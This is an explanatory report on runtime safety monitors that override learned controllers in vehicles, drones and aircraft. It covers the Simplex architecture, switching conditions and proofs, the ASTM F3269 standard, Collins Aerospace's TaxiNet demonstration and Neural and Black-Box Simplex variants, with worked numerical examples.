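# Runtime safety monitors that override learned controllers: how they work and how well their interventions are explained

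## What is a runtime safety monitor, and why put one over a learned controller?

A runtime safety monitor is a component that checks, while a machine is operating, whether its next command or present course is safe. If not, the monitor overrides the controller by blocking the command, changing it, or handing the machine to another controller. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of keeping an unverified controller safe in this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and aircraft.

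In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years before, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the monitor overrode a human pilot. A monitor can also override software, and much of the current interest in doing so comes from software that learns its behaviour instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

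### The control loop and the learned controller

A machine that steers itself runs a control loop. Sensors measure where the machine is and what surrounds it, a controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as motors and brakes carry the command out, and the sensors measure again. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write one turn of the loop as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).

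Here x_k is the state at step k, a set of variables sufficient to predict how the machine and its surroundings behave. u_k is the command, and d_k is a disturbance, which covers wind, motor wear and errors in the model.

An engineer writes the rule that a conventional controller uses to turn measurements into commands. A learned controller gets its rule from training on data or experience, often as a neural network, which is a function with a great many adjustable numbers. The control loop is otherwise the same, but nobody can read the rule any more. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that deep networks can degrade on unfamiliar inputs and are often overconfident when they are wrong.

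Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a controller. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

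Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is working beside a staircase. It earns 1 point for cleaning the last tile, but with probability 0.02 it slips, falls and loses 10 points instead. The expected reward is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, so the best policy is to clean the tile and accept an average of one fall in fifty attempts. With a penalty of 100, the expected reward is −1.02 and the best policy is to skip the tile. Whether the agent behaves safely therefore depends on the size of a penalty that somebody had to choose. Training is a further problem because, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, an agent that learns by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, has to explore a good deal of unsafe behaviour to find out that it is unsafe.

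### Why not prove the controller safe beforehand?

Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires designers to show that their safety constraints hold against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. In 2014 the engineering firm Barron Associates, working on a US Air Force programme, said existing methods could not certify highly complex autonomous systems to the required level. It therefore proposed runtime assurance, with a certified monitor and fallback and an uncertified advanced controller.

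The basic verification question for a neural network is whether any permitted input leads to an output in a specified set, such as a set of dangerous commands. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. This means no known method keeps the worst-case running time manageable as networks grow, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports that all known algorithms fail to scale to large networks. These worst-case results do not prevent engineers from verifying particular small networks.

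Verification is harder when the controller runs in a closed loop, because each command changes the next input. Much of the research on formal analysis has treated networks in isolation, according to *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), and methods for the full loop struggle to bound the reachable states tightly without excessive computation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that when the machine's dynamics are nonlinear, whether the loop stays safe is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. This is true of any controller, learned or not. Engineers work around the problem by computing a set that is certain to contain every reachable state and checking that this larger set avoids danger, although some safe systems fail the check.

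A monitor only has to check whether the command just issued leaves the machine in a state from which it can still stay safe, not establish what the learned controller would do in every situation. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle heading for a wall. Suppose its strongest braking is 1 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can avoid a wall at distance D exactly when v² ≤ 2D. At 3.9 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, it is still safe. If the learned controller then commands full acceleration for a tenth of a second, the vehicle would end up 7.605 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. It would need 8 metres to stop, so the monitor has to reject the command.

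That arithmetic is the same whether the command came from ten lines of code or a large neural network. Verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but its authority to carry them out depends on the monitor.

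Someone must still work out in advance which states are safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard method, which uses a function of the state that is zero or positive only at safe states. This replaces reasoning about every possible future path with a condition to check at each state. The paper cautions that such a function may exist but still be slow to verify. Classical methods for finding one suit systems with few state variables, and for larger systems the paper recommends methods that rely on learning. The monitor also depends on the accuracy of its model and inputs. If the real brakes are worse than the modelled ones, v² ≤ 2D is the wrong test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the check needs fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds.

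### Three parts of every design

The designer of a monitor has to decide what it observes, what triggers an override, and what the override does. Auto GCAS observes the aircraft's motion and compares it with a stored terrain map. It projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and triggers an override when that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. On the F-16, the override is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

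Dario and colleagues describe how monitors for machine-learned vision may observe the operating conditions, how closely an image resembles the training data, or the network's internal activity. To override a command, a monitor can switch to another controller entirely, known as hard switching, or make the smallest correction that makes the command safe. Wang and colleagues note that hard switching leaves the learned controller alone for longest, but can produce jerky motion when that controller keeps driving the machine back to the edge of the safe region. They use the word "monitor" only for the rule that triggers the override, while others, like this report, use it for the whole device.

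The division matters when something goes wrong, because a faulty sensor, an overcautious rule and a badly chosen replacement can all cause the same lurch but need different repairs.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A monitor can raise a false alarm, overriding the controller when no danger was coming, or miss an alarm, failing to override it when danger was. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) evaluate monitors with three measurements: the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains despite it, and the mission performance lost because of it. Missed alarms add to the remaining hazard, while false alarms mostly reduce performance, though a needless override can also be dangerous.

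A monitor can reach zero missed alarms by overriding everything. Hsu and colleagues make the point with a robot that never moves and so never collides, and which customers may return because it does nothing. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that settled for the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. (Constant overriding is safe only if the replacement is safe, of course. A ground robot can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying.)

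When unsafe commands are rare, it is harder for a monitor to catch them without making mostly needless overrides. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commands are unsafe, and a monitor catches 18 of them but also overrides 5% of the safe ones. It makes 18 justified overrides and 49 needless ones, so nearly three in four are false alarms, even though the monitor classifies most commands correctly.

People's tolerance for missed dangers and needless interventions depends on the machine. Lift doors should almost never miss a person in the way, and a needless reopening does little harm. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

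### Two families of monitor

One family of monitors starts from a model of the machine and an explicit safety requirement. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the 1990s, switches to a simpler, verified fallback controller when the learned one brings the machine close to a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. A shield checks each action and blocks or replaces those that its model marks as too dangerous in the current state. In both, the guarantee comes from mathematical analysis and holds only where the model is accurate. The immediate trigger for an override is usually a computed quantity crossing a threshold.

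The other family of monitors learns from recordings. In *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments*, Peddi and Bezzo (2021) gave a mobile robot a library of earlier encounters between people and a moving robot. The monitor uses these to predict whether the robot is about to disturb someone's path, explains the prediction in terms such as distance and speed, and looks for a better speed or lane. A person can read the rule behind the prediction, but because the rule is learned, it inherits gaps and errors from the recordings. It is supported by simulations and experiments rather than a proof.

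"Interference" has a different meaning in each of these literatures. Work on shields uses it for the monitor's changes to an agent's actions. Könighofer and colleagues describe a "minimal interference" criterion, under which a shield should change the actions of as few agents as possible. Peddi and Bezzo use the word for a robot's effect on people. Formally, their robot should keep each person's actual path within a distance δ of the path that person intended. From here on, "interference" means a robot causing a nearby person to leave their intended path, and the monitor's own actions are called "overrides".

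### How a decision tree reaches its answer

Peddi and Bezzo build their monitor from decision trees, which are classifiers that reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. The smallest useful tree has three nodes, a test and two leaves, which hold the answers. If the test is whether a person is less than 2 metres from the robot, "yes" leads to the leaf "interfering" and "no" to the leaf "not interfering". For a person at 1.5 metres, the tree returns "interfering", and the path through it shows the reason, a distance below 2 metres. The other branch gives a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ to change the answer: at 2 metres or more, the tree would have returned "not interfering".

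To set the cut-off during training, the software tries many tests and keeps the one that best separates the recorded cases. Peddi and Bezzo score the separation with the Gini index, 1 − Σp_i², where p_i is the share of cases of kind i in a group. The index is 0 for a group of one kind only and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. Suppose there are ten recordings, five with interference, so the index starts at 0.5. A cut at 2 metres puts four interfering cases and one harmless case on the near side, and one interfering case and four harmless cases on the far side. Each side then scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, which is better than 0.5. To grow the tree further, the software replaces a leaf with another test, perhaps on the robot's speed. The reason for an answer then combines both tests, such as "closer than 2 metres and faster than 0.5 m/s".

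In this example, the leaf's rule is easy to read, but it is wrong for about one in five of the recordings used to build it.

### What people need to know after an override

An operator has to know within seconds that the monitor has taken over, whether to respond, and when control will return. The Auto GCAS requirements cover part of this, since the system must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.

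An engineer reviewing the same event the next morning instead wants to know whether there was any danger or the alarm was false. The engineer also needs to find out whether the trouble began with a sensor, the triggering rule, or the learned controller's command, whether a small change in circumstances would have avoided it, and which component should change before the next run.

An accident investigator needs to know what the sensors reported, what the learned controller commanded, which condition triggered the override, what replaced the command, and whether an earlier override would have prevented the harm. Auto GCAS must record data about every activation, and a good enough log can establish the sequence of events. Working out what would have happened without the override requires a model or a simulation. It is harder still to explain why the learned controller issued an unsafe command.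 Hobbs and colleagues list as a strength of runtime assurance that it works without reference to the controller's inner structure, but for the same reason its records contain nothing about the controller's internal workings.

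## How does the Simplex architecture decide when to hand over to a verified fallback?

Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon designed the Simplex architecture for industrial plants rather than for machine learning. The plants had to install new software, which might contain errors, without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposes an architecture for making such changes safely. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same three authors, traces the need to off-the-shelf components, which keep costs down but make the plant's owner dependent on vendors' upgrades, some of which have bugs.

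Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the Simplex architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process that lays thin films on semiconductor wafers. The new controller runs the process, and a trusted controller stays ready to take over if the new one misbehaves. The same reasoning applies when the untrusted controller is a neural network.

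### The recoverable region

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers verify the fallback and the decision module but not the learned controller, which is used because it performs better than the fallback. It may be faster, smoother or more economical.

The decision module has to hand over control before the machine gets too close to danger for the fallback to save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable region is a set R of admissible states. If the fallback takes over in any state in R, it keeps the machine in R from then on.

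Many admissible states are not recoverable. In the wall example from Hobbs and colleagues, a vehicle that needs 8 metres to stop and has only 7.6 left is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

The recoverable region depends on the fallback. A vehicle whose fallback can only brake has a smaller recoverable region than the same vehicle with a fallback that can also steer around obstacles. When the decision module treats a state as unrecoverable, a different controller might therefore still be able to recover from it.

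### The switching condition

The decision module checks the machine at intervals, and the learned controller is free to act between one check and the next. Let T be the time between checks, x the current state, and Reach(x, T) the set of all states that the machine could pass through during that time with the learned controller in command. The switching condition is then

keep the learned controller in command only if Reach(x, T) ⊆ R.

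If any state in Reach(x, T) lies outside the recoverable region R, the fallback takes over at once. Waiting until the machine had left R would be too late, because the fallback's guarantees don't hold there.

Engineers compute Reach(x, T) in several ways. The most cautious allows for every command the actuators could carry out. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut, shrinking R by the furthest the state could move in one interval and switching when the machine leaves the smaller set. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the state one step ahead under the command the learned controller has just proposed, and switches if that state falls outside the safe region. This gives the learned controller more freedom, but the machine must carry out only that command until the next check. A rule that tests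 only the predicted endpoint also needs a separate argument that the states in between are safe.

### Why the condition keeps the machine safe

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the machine is safe at the start and that if it is safe at any one check, it is also safe at the next.

Suppose the machine is in R at some check. If all of Reach(x, T) lies inside R, the learned controller stays in control, and the machine remains in R through the next check whatever the controller does. If part of Reach(x, T) lies outside R, the fallback takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the machine inside it. Either way, the machine is in R at the next check, where the same argument applies. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and because every state in R is admissible, it never breaks a safety constraint.

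The learned controller's design appears nowhere in this proof. All that matters is the range of commands it can issue, so the result would hold just as well for a controller that chose commands at random. (The machine would then spend most of its time under the fallback, and nobody would want it.)

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

For example, a vehicle is driving at v = 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s², its fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s², and the decision module checks it every T = 0.1 s. The fallback needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable when the gap to the obstacle is at least that long. At 10 m/s this is 10 m.

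The vehicle must nevertheless switch earlier. In the worst case the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 = 1.01 m in that time and reaches v + aT = 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 = 10.40 m to stop. The learned controller may stay in command only if

gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 m.

With a check every 0.5 s, the vehicle could cover 5.25 m and reach 11 m/s before the decision module checked again. Stopping from that speed takes 12.1 m, so the required gap grows to 17.35 m. Slower checking therefore means the learned controller has to hand over nearly six metres earlier.

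Suppose the gap is 11.5 m and the decision module checks it every 0.1 s. The learned controller stays in control and, at worst, accelerates. At the next check the gap is 10.49 m and the speed is 10.2 m/s, so the condition fails and the fallback brakes. The vehicle stops about 9 cm short of the obstacle. If the gap had been 11.4 m and the decision module had failed to switch, the same acceleration would have led to a collision at about 0.4 m/s.

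The worst-case assumption is often pessimistic. At a gap of 11.2 m, this rule overrides even a learned controller that would only have held its speed. A decision module that checked the actual command would predict a gap of 10.2 m at 10 m/s, which is recoverable, and would leave the learned controller in control. The switching rule can therefore cause a needless override even when the model and the measurements are perfect.

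### Finding the region for a real machine

One line of algebra describes the vehicle's recoverable region. The region is harder to describe for most machines, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the constraint on deriving a safe switching rule. Some designs work out algebraic conditions beforehand to reduce computation during operation, while others compute reachable states as the machine runs.

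Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues illustrate their method in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* with two water tanks joined by a pipe. A controller sets the flow into the left tank, and the right tank constantly drains. Neither tank may fill above 0.8 m, and if the right one falls below 0.12 m, it must be back to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. The fallback opens the inflow when the right tank is below 0.35 m and shuts it when the left is above 0.7 m. Starting from a small range of water levels, the analysis computes every level the fallback could produce, until further steps add no new ones. If none of those levels breaks the requirements, they form a proven recoverable region.

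The software has to approximate the reachable levels with simple shapes that are certain to contain them. The errors build up, so the proven region is often smaller than the true one, and the decision module switches more than it needs to. To reduce this, Maderbacher and colleagues extend the region during operation. When the learned controller is about to leave the proven region, the software analyses whether the fallback could keep the system safe from the new state. If it can prove this, it adds the state to the region, and the next visit causes no switch. In the tank example, they ran three crude controllers for 500 cycles each, one with no inflow, one with constant inflow and one with occasional random inflow, and the region grew differently for each.

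### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds for the model, but it applies to the machine only under several assumptions. The vehicle that started 11.5 m from the obstacle had only 9 cm to spare, so each of these assumptions matters.

The decision module needs a correct model of the vehicle. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the module still switches at the same moment, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure may also change the machine's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version that handles physical and software failures together.

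Disturbances must stay within known bounds, because the decision module cannot allow for larger ones than expected. For example, if the road's slope could add up to 0.5 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration and take the same amount from its braking, the module can allow for this by using a = 2.5 and b = 4.5 in the condition. This raises the required gap from 11.41 to 12.69 m.

The measurements must be trustworthy, or have errors small enough to include in the margin. If a rangefinder reads 20 cm too long, the 9 cm of clearance becomes a collision at about 1 m/s. Corrupted sensors are a harder problem because there may be no fixed margin large enough to cover their errors.

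Checks must also happen on time. If the decision module misses one check, the vehicle accelerates for 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s and hits the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the decision module and the fallback must both run correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller, so an operating system crash that stops the decision module or the fallback removes that protection.

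Finally, the fallback has to work. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the Simplex literature for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switching rule without showing how to obtain them. An engineer who makes the same assumption without checking it loses the guarantee. Some later designs try to do without a verified fallback.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, puts the general Simplex argument into a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. Their tool, Plaidypvs, handles hybrid programs, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They can use it to reason about a system with an unspecified component, so the learned controller can remain a black box.

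In their model, S is the safety property, M is the condition under which the learned controller may continue, and τ is the longest time between checks. The engineer also supplies a condition G, which has to be true at the handover for the fallback to succeed. The NASA team proved once, for any pair of controllers, that S always holds if the engineer can show three things:

- At the start, S is true and so is either M or G.
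- From any safe state, running the learned controller under the monitor keeps S true and ends with M or G true.
- From any state where G is true, the fallback keeps S true however long it runs.

These are the steps of the induction above, with G in place of the recoverable region. The second step usually requires a limit on what the learned controller can make the machine do. In the team's examples, this limit is on speed.

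In one example, two drones fly towards each other at the same lateral position, perhaps in a street between tall buildings. The fallback keeps the drone flying forward and moves it sideways with acceleration A until it is a distance D clear, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. The learned controller may continue while the distance between the drones exceeds D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)), where V is the maximum speed of each drone and τ is the time between checks. If D = 20 m, A = 2.5 m/s² and V = 15 m/s, the switch comes at 155 m with a check every half second and at 200 m with a check every two seconds.

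Another example uses a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. The learned controller flies it inside a circle, and when it leaves the circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The permitted airspace therefore needs an outer ring wide enough for the distance flown before the exit is detected and for the turn. The team sets the width to the distance the aircraft can fly in τ, the time between checks, plus twice its largest turning radius. At 25 m/s, with one second between checks and a turning radius of 100 m, the ring must be 225 m wide.

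The remaining example resembles the braking vehicle example. A drone follows another and must stay more than D metres behind it. Both fly at speeds between a minimum and a maximum, which differ by Δ, and the fallback slows the follower to the minimum at a rate A. In the worst case the follower closes at Δ for the whole interval τ before it brakes, so by the reasoning above the gap must exceed D + Δτ + Δ²/(2A). The condition printed in the paper simplifies to D + Δ²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, so the required gap shrinks as the time between checks grows. With Δ = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the printed condition requires 9.98 m beyond D, while the worst case requires 11 m.

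This looks like a slip in the write-up, and it does not affect the general theorem. But it shows a limit of machine-checked proof. The proof covers only the formula entered into the theorem prover, so engineers still have to make sure that the flight software uses the same formula and that the formula describes the aircraft. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system. Their results are proofs about models of drones, without flight tests.

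### The aircraft standard

An aircraft maker who wants approval for such a system also needs to agree with the regulator on what the system must contain. The standards organisation ASTM International addresses this in F3269, first approved in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind but allows wider use, including designs in which a human acts as the unverified controller or the fallback.

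The F3269 standard closely follows Simplex but uses different names. The learned controller is a "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through the accepted aerospace design process, and the fallback is a "recovery function". A safety monitor decides when to hand over, and a switch carries out the decision. F3269 adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the fallback uses them. The input manager rejects values outside the possible range, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and tests whether independent measurements agree.

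F3269 defines two boundaries. The outer one, the predefined bounds, marks the limit of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the fallback takes over. For the braking vehicle, the outer boundary is contact with the obstacle and the inner one is a gap of 11.41 m at 10 m/s. The standard counts the fallback as successful whether it brings the machine back inside the threshold or holds it safely between the two boundaries without ever returning control.

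The designer must also work out where the protection applies. F3269 defines coverage as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

where D_RF contains the operating conditions in which at least one fallback is known to work, and D_M those in which at least one monitor is known to detect trouble. If the monitor works only in daylight and the fallback only on dry runways, the system covers dry runways in daylight, and the standard forbids using it anywhere else.

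Several other requirements correspond to the assumptions of the proof. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, make sure switching does not jolt the aircraft, and detect failures in the monitor and fallback. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

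F3269 does not specify the threshold or how many false alarms are acceptable. Both depend on the aircraft, and a separate safety assessment determines how rigorously the designer must develop each component. Compliance therefore shows that the designer has addressed the right questions, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the designer's analysis.

### A taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network

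Collins Aerospace built a demonstration on the 2017 edition of the standard, using a Boeing neural network called TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes the network. It receives images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance left or right of the runway centreline (the cross-track error) and its angle to that line. A steering controller uses these estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

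The learned component here supplies a measurement, and a wrong measurement leads the steering astray. To catch this, the monitor needs its own estimate of where the aircraft is. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three ways of getting one, all with conventional algorithms:

| Monitor | How it estimates cross-track error | When the system uses it |
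|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity reported by GPS | By preference |
| Computer vision | Detects the painted centreline from edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |

The order makes sense given how errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in GPS velocity puts the position estimate off by a metre after 20 seconds, so the system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS one. The inertial monitor adds up acceleration to get velocity and then adds up velocity to get position, so a constant error of 0.02 m/s² puts its estimate off by a metre after 10 seconds and by four metres after 20. It starts from the best recent estimate from the other two and can cover only a short gap.

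Another monitor checks whether the current camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses its output to help decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. In NORMAL, the network's estimates guide the aircraft at full taxiing speed, while HALT stops it. As in the braking example, the manager takes into account where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is now.

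SLOW exists because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard. If an aircraft is 0.5 m from the centreline, is heading 3 degrees away from it and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. Over that distance it drifts another 1.3 m sideways, which puts it more than 1.5 m from the centreline. From 5 m/s it needs only 6.25 m and drifts 0.3 m. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft stop in time from more positions. Cofer adds that it also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, so some stops turn out to be unnecessary.

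The Collins team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software meets those specifications. The proofs concern the decision logic and do not establish that GPS or the vision algorithm will give a correct position.

To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to guide the aircraft at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. Lighting and shadows at those times differ from anything in the training data, so the networks' estimates were likely to be wrong. Cofer reports that the runtime assurance monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

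The tests show that the parts work together and can catch a serious defect in a network. They give little indication of how often the system would fail, because Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the failure rate or the number of needless stops. The team also chose the defect, and both networks had the same kind, a problem with unfamiliar lighting, which doesn't affect GPS. A test in which GPS was unavailable and glare hid the centreline from the vision algorithm would have been much harder, because only the inertial estimate would have remained.

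Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can always define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures position independently and braking is a simple fallback. When a network recognises something that no simpler instrument can measure, the monitor may need another network.

Collins and Boeing later moved on to aircraft in flight, where halting is impossible. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path and its own aircraft's path under each proposal, then chooses a plan based on whether it keeps the two aircraft far enough apart. The demonstrations covered various angles of approach, a moving storm cell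 and, again, an intentionally defective network. In a separate analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, Cofer and two colleagues found an unintended defect. The network turned away correctly when the two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

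## Can a monitor give control back, do without a verified fallback, or block single actions?

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed disabled after an override until a person re-enabled it, so a single override could end its part in a mission. The machine was safe, but from then on it performed only as well as the fallback. Some later designs return control automatically. Others replace the proof of the fallback with a check during operation, or block individual actions instead of switching to another controller.

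### Returning control to the learned controller

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) makes the condition for reverse switching, which returns control to the learned controller, stricter than the condition for that controller to stay in command. This is meant to avoid constant switching. If the decision module returned control as soon as the ordinary switching condition allowed it, the machine would still be near the edge of the recoverable region, and the controller that drove it there would probably do so again.

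One of their rules simulates what the learned controller would do next. Let F(s, a) mean that action a in state s triggers an override, let π(s) be the action the learned controller would choose, and let f be the model of the machine. The decision module returns control in state s_t only if

F(s_k, π(s_k)) is false for every k from t to t + T, where s_{k+1} = f(s_k, π(s_k)).

In other words, the learned controller gets the machine back if it would cause no override in the next T steps. A simpler rule returns control once the machine is far enough from any state in which the learned controller would trigger an override. (The formula printed for this second rule uses the largest distance to such a state, where it needs the smallest.)

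Phan and colleagues apply the distance rule to a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it can stop within 0.2 m, and it has to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. The rule adds 0.01 m for gaps between the distance sensors, so at top speed the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the furthest the rover can travel in five steps of 0.1 s, so at least four steps pass before another override is possible.

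The size of this extra distance does not affect safety, because the decision module keeps checking every command after it returns control. A poorly chosen distance only makes the two controllers alternate too often or keeps the fallback in control too long.

### Turning unsafe proposals into training data

A learned controller that is given back control unchanged is likely to repeat its mistake, so Neural Simplex retrains it while the fallback is in control. At each step the learned controller proposes an action, which the machine does not carry out. Instead, the software simulates one step of the action's effect and scores it. An action that would have triggered an override gets a large penalty, and any other action gets the usual reward for performance. The training algorithm adjusts the network using the state, the proposed action, the simulated next state and the score.

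In the rover experiment, the penalty was 20,000 points and the reward for reaching the target was 10,000. Every other action subtracted 1 point plus 20 points for each metre between the rover and the target.

The software could instead train the network on the fallback's actions, but Phan and colleagues did not want it to imitate a controller that performs worse. In their pendulum-balancing experiment, controllers trained only on safe replacement actions went on to propose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers penalised for unsafe proposals during training did so in none.

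To test retraining on the rover, they started it from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and was in command for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then ran the network alone, without the monitor, from the same 1,000 starting positions at four stages of retraining:

| Updates | Runs with an unsafe proposal | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target | Average total reward |
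|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

Unsafe proposals fell by more than 90%. Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover had met. Performance did not improve steadily, though, and after 20,000 updates the rover timed out more often and earned less reward than before retraining. The monitor is still needed because eight unsafe runs remained. The obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout training and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement would carry over to a new field.

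The other experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin is especially dangerous because the device cannot remove it, and the fallback can only switch the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the initial network. The fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test, the initial network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs. The retrained network never did, and it earned 2.9 times the average reward of the initial one.

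These figures show that retraining can repair a very poor controller, but not how much it would improve a good one. The monitor's definition of a recoverable state also covers only low glucose. The monitor does not enforce the upper limit of 11 mmol/L, and switching off the pump could not bring glucose back below that limit anyway. Only the training reward discourages high glucose.

### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback correct

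Neural Simplex still needs a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under software control. The architecture's decision module always stores a sequence of commands it has already checked, which the machine can follow if anything goes wrong.

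The sequence must be permanently safe. This means that the machine remains in admissible states while it carries out the commands, and afterwards if it repeats the last command forever. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback, which may be another neural network, adds further commands to form a complete plan.
3. The decision module uses a model to check whether the plan is permanently safe. If so, the plan replaces the stored one.
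4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored, and the decision module removes that command from the plan.

The machine continues with the old plan if the new one fails the check, if either controller crashes, or if the check takes too long.

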